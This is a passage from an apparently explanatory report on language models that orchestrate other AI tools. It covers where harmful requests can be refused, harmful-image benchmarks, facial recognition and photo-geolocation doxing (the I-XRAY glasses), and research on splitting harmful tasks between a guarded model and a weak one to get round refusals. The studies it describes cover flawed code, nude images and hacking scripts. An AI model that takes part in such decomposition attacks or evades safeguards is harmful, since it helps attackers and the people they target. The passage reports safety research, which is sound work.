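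1. In the planning stage, ChatGPT split the request into tasks. Task 0 was to detect the pose, and task 1 was to draw a girl reading in that pose. The plan marked task 1 as dependent on task 0 and left a placeholder for its result.
2. In the selection stage, the software listed the most downloaded models for each type of task, and ChatGPT chose one from their descriptions.
3. In the execution stage, the chosen models ran. The software replaced the placeholder with the detected pose before it started task 1. Tasks that did not depend on each other could run at the same time.
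4. In the response stage, ChatGPT read the results and wrote an answer for the user.

ChatGPT finished the plan before any other model had produced anything, and it never inspected the final picture. If the pose detector mistook a chair leg for an arm, the girl in the picture might have a third arm, and no later stage would return the picture for correction.

In October 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a simpler system with one image generator, DALL-E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how GPT-4 talked with the user and wrote the generator's prompts, filling in details when a request was vague. For example, a user who asked for a portrait of a veterinarian got a full scene. GPT-4 sometimes added too much, and early versions put people into scenes when users hadn't asked for them.

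Loops replaced HuggingGPT's fixed stages. In a loop, the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the previous one. The harness runs the loop, and *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) treats its tools, memory, permission limits and feedback as the parts that enable a language model to finish long tasks. ChatGPT has since moved from DALL-E 3 to native image generation, though OpenAI's developer tools still let a language model call a separate image generator.

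### What the language model adds

In *Fable*, the generators supplied what Claude could not easily produce in code: a singing voice, a moving actor and sets that look like real paper and plywood. Claude supplied the story, the prompts and the order of the shots. It also kept the film consistent by basing each set's book page and life-size stage on the same SVG plate. Consistency is hard to get from a video model alone. dawndrain (2026), a hobbyist who made a film by having Claude write prompts for an earlier version of Seedance, recalls that a film made with Google's Veo 3 the year before consisted of "completely disjointed eight-second clips".

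It is less clear how much better Claude is at directing than a person or another model. dawndrain started using the tools after seeing an impressive side-by-side video in which Claude Fable seemed to direct far better than Claude Opus. After trying them, dawndrain concluded that the result was "at least somewhat fake", because Fable was not a dramatically better director, though it was certainly possible to get such footage.

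The best experiment on prompts tested single images. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, paid people to write at least ten prompts each. In the first task, 1,893 participants tried to copy a target image. Each used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts without their knowledge. The researchers used a neural network to score each picture's similarity to the target.

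People with DALL-E 3 beat people with DALL-E 2 by 0.0164 on this scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, the advantage shrank by 58%, to 0.0069. GPT-4 had added details and changed wording that people had chosen to match the target. In a second task, 1,857 participants designed logos for invented organisations, such as a brewery in Vermont, and the rewriting made no significant difference.

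Jahani and colleagues also ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. In the copying task, the better generator accounted for about half of the improvement, and the other half came from people writing prompts that suited it. In the logo task, the generator accounted for about 93% of the improvement. Good prompts therefore seem to matter most when there is a definite target. Much of a film has a definite target, because Claudia has to look the same in every shot.

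However, the 58% loss is weak evidence of how well Claude would do. GPT-4 received only the text of each prompt, so it never saw the target image and could not correct a bad result. The experiment also had no group in which a model wrote all the prompts itself. A fairer test would give a person and a model the same target, generator and number of attempts, and let both see the result of each attempt. A test with films would also need judges who don't know whether a person or a model directed each one.

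### Tests of orchestrators

Shen and colleagues tested HuggingGPT with different language models directing the same collection of specialist models. Human experts judged its results on 130 requests. It fully resolved 63% of them with GPT-3.5 directing, 16% with Vicuna-13b and 7% with Alpaca-13b, two small open models of the time. Good specialists were therefore of little use to a director that could not organise them. Vicuna's plans passed the experts' basic check 79% of the time, so most of its failures probably came from plans that looked acceptable but didn't make sense, or from later stages.

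Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, trained a small model to direct others. Their Orchestrator has 8 billion parameters (learned numbers), far fewer than leading models have. It reads a list of tools and their descriptions, then reasons about the next step, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating these steps for up to 50 rounds. The tools include web search, a program that runs code, and other language models, among them GPT-5. To produce the description of each language model, the researchers had that model attempt ten tasks and asked another model to write up its strengths and weaknesses.

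They trained the Orchestrator by reinforcement learning. A wrong final answer earned nothing. A right one earned a reward that depended on how much money and time the Orchestrator had spent and whether it had used the tools the user preferred. They then compared it with ordinary models, which received only instructions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

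| Model in charge | No tools | Search and code | Search, code and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| Orchestrator | not tested | not tested | 37.1 |

Qwen3-8B, the open-weight model from which Su and colleagues made the Orchestrator, could answer almost none of these questions. Once it could call stronger models, it answered nearly a third, mostly by passing the work to GPT-5. This is the clearest case so far of a missing ability returning through another model. The small model only had to identify questions that were too hard for it and pass them on, without learning anything new.

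GPT-5 scored 14 points lower with helpers than without them. It gave most of the work to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker model. A strong model is therefore not automatically a good orchestrator, at least when it is given only instructions.

The Orchestrator's combination gain is only 2 percentage points over its best competitor working alone, GPT-5 with search and code, which scored 35.1. The gain over GPT-5 without tools is almost 14 points, but most of that comes from search and code. The Orchestrator improved more on cost, averaging 9.2 cents per question across this test and another one, compared with 30.2 cents for GPT-5 with search and code.

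The helpers still limit what an orchestrator can do. When Su and colleagues replaced the helper models with ones the Orchestrator had not been trained with, and left out GPT-5, its score fell from 37.1 to 22.0. The next-best model directing the same helpers scored 17.8. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would score differently. The test also differs from directing a film because its questions have right answers that software can check.

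### Who can refuse

At least six companies could have refused some part of *Fable*. Anthropic runs Claude, OpenAI and Suno run their own generators, and ByteDance developed Seedance. Claude's requests reached Seedance through Higgsfield and Replicate, two platforms that host models or resell access to them. The published record lists the video takes that the platforms returned, so it doesn't show whether any company blocked a request.

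The language model is the first point where a harmful request can be stopped. It usually has the most information about the user's purpose, because its context includes the brief and the whole conversation. It can refuse to write a prompt, or write a harmless one instead. OpenAI used DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting partly for this, and GPT-4 was supposed to remove the names of public figures from a prompt before passing it to the image model.

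Such rewriting is a weak safeguard if users can persuade the model not to do it. Jahani and colleagues needed one group's prompts to reach DALL-E 3 unchanged, so they began each prompt with an instruction telling GPT-4 not to change it. GPT-4 still did some rewriting, but much less. The pictures they requested were harmless, though, and the instruction may work less well against changes GPT-4 makes for safety.

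The next place a developer can add checks is the tool server, the software that receives the model's request and carries it out. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an assistant with a registry that sets out, for each tool, who may use it, what the system must log, and where the developer can attach safety checks. One model chooses the tools, and a second writes the replies but cannot call tools or start new actions. A developer could set up an image tool in the same way, for example by having it refuse any request to edit an uploaded photograph of a person. Such checks work only if the developer wants them, and someone who builds a system for forging documents will not add a check against forgery.

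The generator is the third place where a request can be refused. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI removed the most explicit images from the training data, kept lists of blocked words, and used classifiers on users' messages and the finished images. Testers got around the text checks with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood, but a check on the finished image doesn't depend on the user's wording. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes similar layers of safeguards for a later product. A user can also give the well-guarded generator only the difficult but harmless part of the work and leave the forbidden part to a weaker, less guarded model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tried this with DALL-E 3.

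Finally, a hosting platform can apply its own rules to every model it runs. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, developers using DALL-E 3 on the Azure cloud service could not switch off prompt rewriting, though they could read the rewritten prompt afterwards. A platform can also see a customer's requests over time and close the account, which a model that handles one prompt at a time cannot do.

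Users often can't tell which of these stopped them. In *How the work is made*, Claude Opus 4.7 describes an art project in which it wrote prompts for Z-Image Turbo, an image model running on the Comfy Cloud platform. It says the image model "refuses certain subjects" and changes others, but a filter on the platform could equally have caused the refusals.

Usage policies add written rules to these technical checks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including developers and the people who use their products. Its stated aim is to prevent uses that "create or contribute to real-world harm". The word "contribute" matters because a prompt does harm only after another company's generator turns it into a picture. On a plain reading, a user who has Claude write prompts for forged medical records breaks the policy even if Claude never processes the image.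 Anthropic can act only if it notices the violation, and it may never see the picture because applications don't have to send it back to Claude.

### Generators that rarely refuse

Many harmful pictures contain nothing that looks harmful. A cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medicines may show only smiling children, and a forged bank record may show only a table. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how image generators handle requests for such pictures. FVH stands for functional visual harm, or harm that comes from what people can do with a picture, whatever it shows. The benchmark has 669 prompts in five groups: instructions for harmful acts, false evidence, fake app screens, imitations of official sources, and persuasive material.

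The 11 generators refused an average of 2.45% of the prompts. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, 36 of the 669 prompts (5.38%), and Wan 2.7 Image refused three. Human reviewers checked that each prompt stated a clear harmful objective, among other criteria, and at least four of the five had to approve it.

The pictures were also good enough to use. Three AI judges scored how fully each picture carried out the harmful request on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.46. Their scores agreed closely with those of human raters on a sample of 300 pictures. Generators that followed prompts more accurately produced more harmful pictures, so the problem will probably grow as generators improve, unless their developers add better checks.

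Five existing safety detectors missed most of these pictures. Zhu and colleagues tested them on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds. Working from the image alone, the detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of the harmful ones. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 answer separate questions about each picture's content, its potential for harm and how the design supported that harm. This method caught 90.8% of the harmful images and flagged none of the harmless ones. A platform that checks millions of pictures would need a larger test, because a false-alarm rate of 1% could still produce no false alarms in a sample of 200.

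One detector, Llama Guard 4, caught 14.6% of the harmful images when given only the image and 43% when also given the prompt. The purpose of a forged record is easier to recognise from the request than from the record itself, but a language model that writes the prompt may leave the purpose out. For example, a user might tell Claude that a hospital notice is meant to frighten tenants out of a building. If Claude then sent the generator only a description of a notice with a logo and three lines of text, no other model in the system would have received the purpose.

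The language model's refusals matter more when the generator's own check is weak. Suppose a language model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 90% of them. If the generator refuses 2.45% of the remaining 100, about 98 harmful pictures get through. Raising the language model's refusal rate to 95% would cut this to about 49. If the generator also refused 90% of what it received, the same improvement would cut the number from 10 to 5. This calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. In practice, a request that gets past one may well get past the other, in which case two strong checks would let through more than 5.

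FVH-Bench does not show how often people ask for such pictures or how much harm they would do. OpenAI has said that its safeguards for DALL-E 3 differed in some cases between ChatGPT and the developer interface, so refusal rates for one interface may not hold for another.

The language model's check also doesn't stop a user from typing a prompt straight into the generator. When the model refuses, the user loses only what it would have added, such as planning and consistency across many pictures. Refusal therefore does little to prevent a single forged notice, but more to prevent a set of fifty matching documents. Someone who wants the full set can still get the planning from an open-weight model, such as Qwen3-8B.

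## Face recognition withheld from assistants and rebuilt with search tools

A model can cause harm by what it reports about a picture. In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and trained it to refuse to name people in photographs. It also refused to say whether two photographs showed the same person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 misused for facial recognition*, GPT-4 could still recognise prominent people, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because it had seen many pictures of them in training.

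OpenAI has published its reasons for withholding face recognition, unlike Anthropic's for leaving image output out of Claude, which are not public. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) cites privacy, laws on analyzing faces, and the risk of bias, since earlier facial recognition systems had worked less well for some races than for others.

OpenAI tested GPT-4V's refusal to identify people on public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and used pictures of employees to represent private individuals. The model refused more than 98% of the requests, and its accuracy fell to 0%. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 20%. The 0% therefore reflects the refusal training and does not measure how many faces the model could recognize.

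The refusal disadvantaged blind people. Be My Eyes, a company that makes tools for people with poor sight, tested GPT-4V with a group that had grown to 16,000 people by September 2023. Testers repeatedly asked to know what the people around them looked like. OpenAI decided to let the app describe faces without naming anyone. It hoped to let blind users identify people one day, and left open whether a model should name public figures such as Alan Turing.

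GPT-4's refusal to identify strangers in photographs made very little difference, because anyone who wanted to name a stranger needed a face-matching service anyway. The Decoder notes that GPT-4 did not recognise people with few pictures online and fell far short of Clearview AI and PimEyes, two such services.

### The I-XRAY glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY by combining a face search engine, a language model and a pair of camera glasses. The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes the system. Ray-Ban Meta glasses streamed video to Instagram, and a program picked out the faces in it. PimEyes, the face search engine, found web pages showing the same face. A language model read those results, suggested a name and occupation, and looked up the name on a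 people-search site, which could supply a home address, a phone number and the names of relatives.

The students tried I-XRAY on strangers at a railway station. Nguyen approached one man and asked whether he was the person who worked on minority issues for Muslims in India. The question shocked the man, who worked in biotechnology but had once been a journalist and had written about marginalised communities in India. A month later he learned that he was in a viral video, with his name wrong in the captions.

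The students told the newspaper that identification took about a minute and a half and worked on about a third of the people they tried, although the video makes it look instant and reliable. Belanger reports in *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds* that the students claimed to have identified dozens of people, but that some of the results were contested.

These figures come from a demonstration, and the students did not publish an error rate. A failure could mean the system found nobody or named the wrong person, and a wrong name could send a stalker to someone else's home. The students also did not compare I-XRAY with a person searching the same websites by hand. People near Harvard may have more pictures of them and articles about them online than most people do, so the system might work less often elsewhere.

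Nguyen and Ardayfio kept the code private because they wanted to warn people without giving them the tool. They took a month to decide whether to post even the video, according to *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?* (Henkel and Kremer, 2024). Ardayfio reasoned that far more people would learn to protect themselves than would misuse the idea. But they had written the code in only four days, so keeping it private would not delay a competent imitator for long.

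### Where the names came from

I-XRAY failed to identify Joseph Cox, a reporter for the technology site 404 Media, because he had opted out of the face search engine PimEyes. The glasses and the language model still worked, but PimEyes no longer returned pages that showed his face. This is only one case, but it shows that the identifying knowledge was in PimEyes' database and that the language model only combined what the database returned.

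In their document *I-XRAY*, Nguyen and Ardayfio credit language models with making the process fully automatic. A model could connect a name in one article with a name in another and pick out personal details from the text. A patient person could do the same, so the model mostly saved time and effort. That saving matters much more to someone who wants to identify every passer-by than to someone obsessed with one person.

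The language model's refusal to name a face was never tested, because the model only read text that a face search had already found. The same kind of text could have come from a user summarising search results about an author. The students have not said which model they used, but a refusal trained on photographs would probably not have stopped them. To catch this use, a developer would have to train the model to detect when someone is compiling a private person's address and relatives. The model would then have to distinguish a stalker from a user looking for a lost cousin.

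Each company involved could describe its own part as harmless. A Meta spokesman said the students' method would work with any camera, and that the glasses have a light that shows when they are recording. The man at the station did not notice the light, and Belanger reports that the students covered it up. PimEyes said it does not identify people, because it only links to pages with their photographs. It later removed the students' access, and its chief executive said they had uploaded photographs of people without consent. PimEyes could therefore control who used its service, but it acted only after the students had used it on strangers.

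### Guessing where a photograph was taken

A photograph of a stranger can also reveal where they live. OpenAI did not require GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify where a picture was taken. The company acknowledged the privacy risk but found that the model usually could not identify a location more precisely than the city.

By 2025 that was out of date. OpenAI's o3 could reason at length about a picture, enlarge parts of it and search the web. The instructions for *REVERSE* (2026), a research system for locating photographs, combine these abilities by having the model zoom in on a sign that is too small to read and then search for the words. The model may not know a pharmacy in the background of a holiday picture, but once it can read the name on the blurred sign, a search can find the address.

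Unlike the language model in I-XRAY, o3 can also use its own extensive knowledge to narrow down a place from the plants, the buildings and the style of the licence plates. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Doxing via the Lens* with 500 photographs they had taken in California, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. They asked 13 models for the address and compared their answers with those of 268 people who could search the web but had little practice at locating photographs.

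With one guess per photograph, o3 came within 564 metres of the true location 14.7% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the people. California law treats a location that exact as sensitive personal information. The median error was 5.5 km for o3 and 37 km for the people. However, o3 gave a usable address for only 81% of the photographs, while the people answered nearly all of them.

Claude models gave a usable address for only 9% to 24% of the photographs, perhaps partly because they were declining to answer. When Luo and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to reason about the visual clues first, it gave an answer for 94% of the photographs it had previously left unanswered. For only 3.9% of those photographs was the answer within 564 metres of the true location.

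The experiment does not separate the effect of tools from the model's own ability. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, ran several models with and without web search. They took 310 photographs from YouTube and Bilibili, a Chinese video site, where people had explained how to work out each location. Some photographs had coordinates as the answer. For the rest, the answer was a place name, and a model earned partial credit if it got the country and city right but the street wrong. The results for the YouTube photographs were:

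| Model | Within 1 km, no search (%) | Within 1 km, with search (%) | Place-name score, no search | Place-name score, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 79.7 | 90.1 |
| o4-mini | 27.1 | 52.7 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 63.5 | 78.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.1 | 65.6 | 79.6 | 84.7 |

Search nearly doubled the share of photographs that o4-mini, a smaller model, placed within a kilometre, but it hardly changed the result for o3. The ten-point rise in o3's place-name score amounts to about three photographs, because the published percentages imply that only about 26 YouTube photographs had place names as answers. The locations had also been revealed in public videos, so a search could in principle find the answer directly.

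On the Bilibili photographs, mostly of places in China, o3's place-name score fell slightly with search, from 23.9 to 22.0. Search also didn't help in a separate test in which models chose between four countries. Search helps when a picture contains something specific to look up, but Qian and colleagues had removed the easy pictures from that test, such as those with flags, which left little to search for.

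More specialised tools can improve results a little further. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that crops useful details from a picture and submits the picture itself to image search engines, instead of first describing it in words. The agent beat o3 by about 3 to 5% on average and cut the share of "unknown" answers by more than half. It also reused prompts modelled on earlier successes, so search and cropping do not account for all of the improvement.

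Zhang and colleagues also found that both the plain models and the agent declined to guess where a photograph was taken when it carried a visible watermark prohibiting geolocation. Photographers can use this simple defence, but it works only if the person who wants the location leaves the watermark in place and uses a model that follows it.

### Glasses, assistants and face search in 2026

Meta had built an early prototype of face recognition glasses before I-XRAY, but held the feature back over legal and ethical concerns. In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that the company had put code for a face recognition feature, internally called NameTag, into its glasses' phone app. Once switched on, NameTag would identify people seen by the camera and alert the wearer. Meta had not enabled it and said it was only exploring the technology,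 though it had added core parts as early as January, according to Horne (2026) in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*.

Meta removed the code one day after the report, when the app was already on more than 50 million phones (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026). The removal shows that publicity can stop a company quickly, but Meta could put the code back in a later update. In September it introduced glasses without a camera, which cannot recognise faces, and it sells them alongside its camera models (Holloway, *Meta unveils camera-free smart glasses as privacy pressure builds*, 2026).

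Assistants still differ in how they respond to faces. *MMPB* (2025), a study of how well models recognise people and things that matter to a particular user, describes GPT-4V, Claude and Gemini as trained to avoid identifying people by default. In an example from *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), a model declines to name a person in costume and offers to discuss the scene instead.

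Gemini 3 Pro guessed at a person's identity in a test for *Contrastive Privacy* (2026). The researchers had altered a picture of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio to hide his identity, then asked who was in it. Gemini named Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson, and gave different names when asked again. Wrong guesses like these can harm people who are not in the picture.

By October 2024, Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, had been fined $33 million for privacy violations. European Union law generally requires a person's consent before anyone collects their facial recognition data, but Massachusetts, where the students tested I-XRAY, does not prohibit identifying people this way. PimEyes has blocked access from 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, because it feared that governments would use the service against dissidents.

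PimEyes also lets people remove themselves from its results for free. Opting out protects a person from every system that relies on PimEyes, whichever language model it uses. But privacy experts told Henkel and Kremer they doubted anyone could disappear completely from such search engines. The students conceded that new engines might not offer an opt-out.

### Whether assistants should keep refusing

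The best argument for refusing to identify faces is that most people who wonder about a stranger will not go to much trouble to find out who it is. Someone on a train with an assistant already open would need only a photograph and one question. If the assistant declines, that person has to find a face search engine, upload the picture and read through the results. Nguyen said that before the video, almost nobody he and Ardayfio talked to had heard of PimEyes.

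The counterargument is that a specialised service already does the job better than an assistant working from memory, so a determined stalker loses a few minutes at most. The students' video had over 20 million views, so their warning told many people about the service that the refusal was supposed to keep out of casual reach. How much the refusal prevents depends on how many people give up after the assistant declines, which none of these tests measured.

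The refusal would matter more if an assistant could use a face search engine, because it could then look up almost anyone with pictures online, even people whose faces it didn't remember. To prevent this, a developer has to control which tools the assistant can use and what it may do with the results, as well as what it says about a photograph.

There is also a case for refusing less. A blind user might give an assistant a labelled picture of her sister and ask whether her sister is in the room. She already knows the name, so the assistant would reveal much less than a face search would. *MMPB* reports that models given a labelled reference picture often still answer "Unknown" to such questions, and attributes this mainly to safety training. But a stalker could use the same feature to watch for a particular woman in a crowd, and the assistant would see the same kind of request from both users.

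## Two safe models combined: the experiments of Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt

In 2024 experiments by Jones and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, the guarded model receives only harmless requests. It answers them as its developer intended, and a second model turns the answers into something harmful. This case is even harder for a developer to handle than one that requires telling a stalker from a blind user.

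Many harmful tasks contain one part that is difficult but harmless and another that is easy but harmful. An attacker can split such a task between two models without needing a jailbreak. A leading model can do the difficult part, and a weak model that seldom refuses can do the harmful part, even though the leading model would refuse the harmful part and the weak model couldn't do the whole task alone.

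### What counts as a safe model

In computer security, a threat model describes what an attacker wants and what they have to work with. Jones and colleagues give the attacker a set of models M and a test r. For any output o, r(o) = 1 if o is the harmful thing the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. At each turn, the attacker reads all earlier prompts and answers, picks a model from M and writes it a prompt. The attacker wins if an output passes the test within N turns, and loses otherwise. If M contains only one model, this is ordinary misuse of that model.

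In the conference version of the paper, Jones and colleagues call a model "safe" for a task if it fails to do that task by itself. By this narrow definition, Claude 3 Opus is safe because it refuses, and Llama 2 70B is safe because it lacks the skill, even if it doesn't refuse. Developers usually test models this way, one at a time, and the experiments challenge that practice.

The attacker also has to be limited in some way, because someone who can already write a piece of malware could have a model copy it out, which would prove nothing about the model. Jones and colleagues therefore consider attackers who need a single automatic strategy for many tasks, and attackers who want something no human could produce. Their experiments mostly concern the first kind of attacker.

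### Code with a hidden flaw

An attacker might contribute a useful program to an open-source project, hide a security flaw in it, and exploit the flaw once people have installed the program. To test this, Jones and colleagues used 300 examples, made from 100 programming tasks with three possible flaws each. They had one of three Claude 3 models write a sound program and one of five weaker open models add the flaw.

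With Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B reached the 42.7% success rate mentioned earlier. Refusals explain only part of why Llama fails on its own. It gave no program for 46% of direct requests. When it first wrote a program and then edited it, that share fell to 3%, but its success rate rose only from 2.0% to 3.3%. Llama therefore mostly lacked a good program to start from, which Claude supplied.

Llama 2 13B reached only 4.0% with the same help from Claude 3 Opus, because it refused 84% of the time. The smaller Llama 2 7B refused less and reached 10.0%. Mistral 7B almost never refused and did best, with 49.7%. It has about a tenth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, so a weak model that rarely refuses can be more useful to an attacker than a large one.

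### Pictures, hacking scripts and tweets

The image experiment paired DALL-E 3, which refuses to depict nudity, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model. The goal was a realistic nude picture of an adult that matched a caption. For 100 captions describing unrealistic scenes, such as lunch in space, the pair succeeded 30% of the time, while neither model alone exceeded 2%. DALL-E 3 contributed a realistic picture of the described scene that didn't break its rules.

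Some tasks are less obvious to divide into parts than making a picture or a program. For 130 hacking scripts, Jones and colleagues had the weak model propose related harmless tasks. The strong model solved these, and the weak model used the solutions as examples. With help from Claude 3 Opus, the success rate of Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, rose from 10.8% to 21.5%.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt used the same method to write tweets meant to make particular readers think less of a politician. GPT-4 used old tweets to simulate the readers and predict their reactions. Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better together than Mistral alone, and the difference was larger when a tweet had to work on two readers at once.

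The table gives the combination gain for some of these pairs. For pictures in unrealistic settings, for example, the gain is 30 − 2 = 28 percentage points. The column for the best single model includes runs in which that model did the task step by step on its own.

| Task | Pair | Together (%) | Best model alone (%) | Combination gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 42.7 | 3.3 | 39.4 |
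| Flawed code | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 49.7 | 24.3 | 25.4 |
| Flawed code | Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku | 24.3 | 25.3 | −1.0 |
| Nude pictures, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Nude pictures, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 | 30 | 2 | 28 |
| Nude pictures, yoga | Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 | 54 | 12 | 42 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral and Claude 3 Opus | 21.5 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
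| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Haiku | 3.8 | 10.8 | −7.0 |
| Tweets, one reader | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 71.7 | 68.0 | 3.7 |
| Tweets, two readers | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 33.7 | 25.3 | 8.4 |

Combining models did not always help an attacker. Mixtral alone wrote the flawed code it was asked for 25.3% of the time from a single request. Splitting the job into steps lowered this to 16.3%, and adding Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, raised it only to 24.3%. For hacking scripts, an attacker with access to both Haiku and Mistral 7B would have done better with Haiku alone, because Haiku answered nearly half of these requests when it worked in steps and wrote better scripts than Mistral.

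In the tweet experiment, most of the improvement came without Claude. Mistral's success rate with one reader rose from 47.3% to 68.0% when it worked in steps by itself, and adding Claude raised it by another 3.7 percentage points. That last gain is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Jones and colleagues describe the gains from combining the models as 5% and 33%, but these are relative increases, equal to 3.7 and 8.4 percentage points.

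### How much the results can bear

GPT-4 read each program and judged whether it would work and, in the first experiment, whether it contained the flaw. Nobody ran the programs, so one that looked right but crashed could count as a success. Jones and colleagues considered expert checks of all 12,000 outputs too expensive, and some of the team struggled to judge the code without a language model's help.

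Mistakes by the judge, GPT-4, are a serious problem only if they favour the pairs. Jones and colleagues think this unlikely, because the same weak model writes the final script whether or not it has had help. But a script based on Claude's code may look more professional, and GPT-4 could score it higher for that even if the code fails. This could explain a gain of a few percentage points, but it is much less likely to explain the jump from 3.3% to 42.7%.

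The tasks were also synthetic. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming tasks, the list of flaws and the hacking tasks, so they may suit Claude better than tasks from real attackers would. The tweet experiment is the furthest from reality. GPT-4 guessed how invented readers would react, which is weak evidence of how real voters would. The readers' histories came from accounts that a Russian disinformation operation had run.

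Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves, after shuffling them and hiding which method had produced each one. DALL-E 3's images look much better than Stable Diffusion's, though, so a labeller could often have guessed the method. Independent raters would have been better, but a gap of 28 points is hard to explain by biased labelling.

The models are also old. Jones and colleagues queried them in April and May 2024. They found that success generally rose when either model in the pair was better, so they expected the risk to grow as models improved. But a better open model also needs less help, as Mixtral did, so combining it with another model can add less even while the danger increases. The 42.7% figure applies to two models from that time, and newer pairs need their own tests.

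### Tests with newer models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test. Many older sets of harmful questions are so easy that a weak open model can answer them without a strong model's help. Others are so mild that strong models seldom refuse them. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions, then kept those that strong models gave the same answer to, guarded models refused and weak models got wrong. This left only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

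GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. A weak model that split each question into harmless-looking parts and used GPT-5's answers to them scored 45.3%, or 50.6% after being trained to split harmless questions. The best jailbreak in the test scored 18.7%. With o3-mini, which rarely refused, splitting raised the score only from 77.7% to about 82%.

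The jump from 1.3% overstates the benefit to an attacker, because the questions were multiple choice and a random guess scores better than a refusal. Brown and colleagues therefore define misuse uplift as the attack's success rate minus that of the weak model alone, which was near chance. Splitting did worse than asking the strong model directly on harmless questions that it would answer anyway. The gain on the refused questions therefore came from getting past the refusals rather than from extra computation.

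Both this test and the one by Jones and colleagues use a fairly rigid plan. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, let the weak model work in a loop, try things for itself, and consult a strong model whenever it got stuck. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, used open models whose refusals someone had removed, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the consultants. They chose tasks that the strong model could do, that it refused under an added safety instruction, and that the weak model failed three times with the same harness but no consultant. CyBench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench of known flaws in real software. The table shows how many of these tasks each weak model then solved:

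| Weak model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

The choice of weak model evidently matters a lot. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks without help, but only Gemma made much use of the consultants. On one task Gemma succeeded after three consultations. Muse consulted Claude 66 times over three attempts and failed, partly because it repeatedly sent Claude requests to read files that only Muse could open. The small models that directed HuggingGPT had similar trouble using their specialists.

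There are two reasons to read these numbers cautiously. A model that fails a task three times will sometimes solve it by luck in the next three attempts, so the consultant may have contributed little to a result like 2 of 21. The refusals are also partly artificial, since GPT-5.5 refused the chosen tasks only because of the added instruction. With its ordinary safeguards, it solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when asked directly. The experiment shows that splitting a task can get around a strict policy, but for these particular tasks an attacker could have just asked GPT-5.5.

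Russinovich and colleagues also had a language model score written answers to harmful biology requests on a 100-point scale. Gemma-4-31B averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the harness, and 83.1 with both the harness and a consultant. The consultant added little or nothing when it withheld crucial information that was plainly useful for a weapon. A higher score does not show that anyone could carry out what the answer describes.

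A guarded model's answers can also be used after the conversation to train another model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted leading model in one hazardous field.

### How harmless answers leak information

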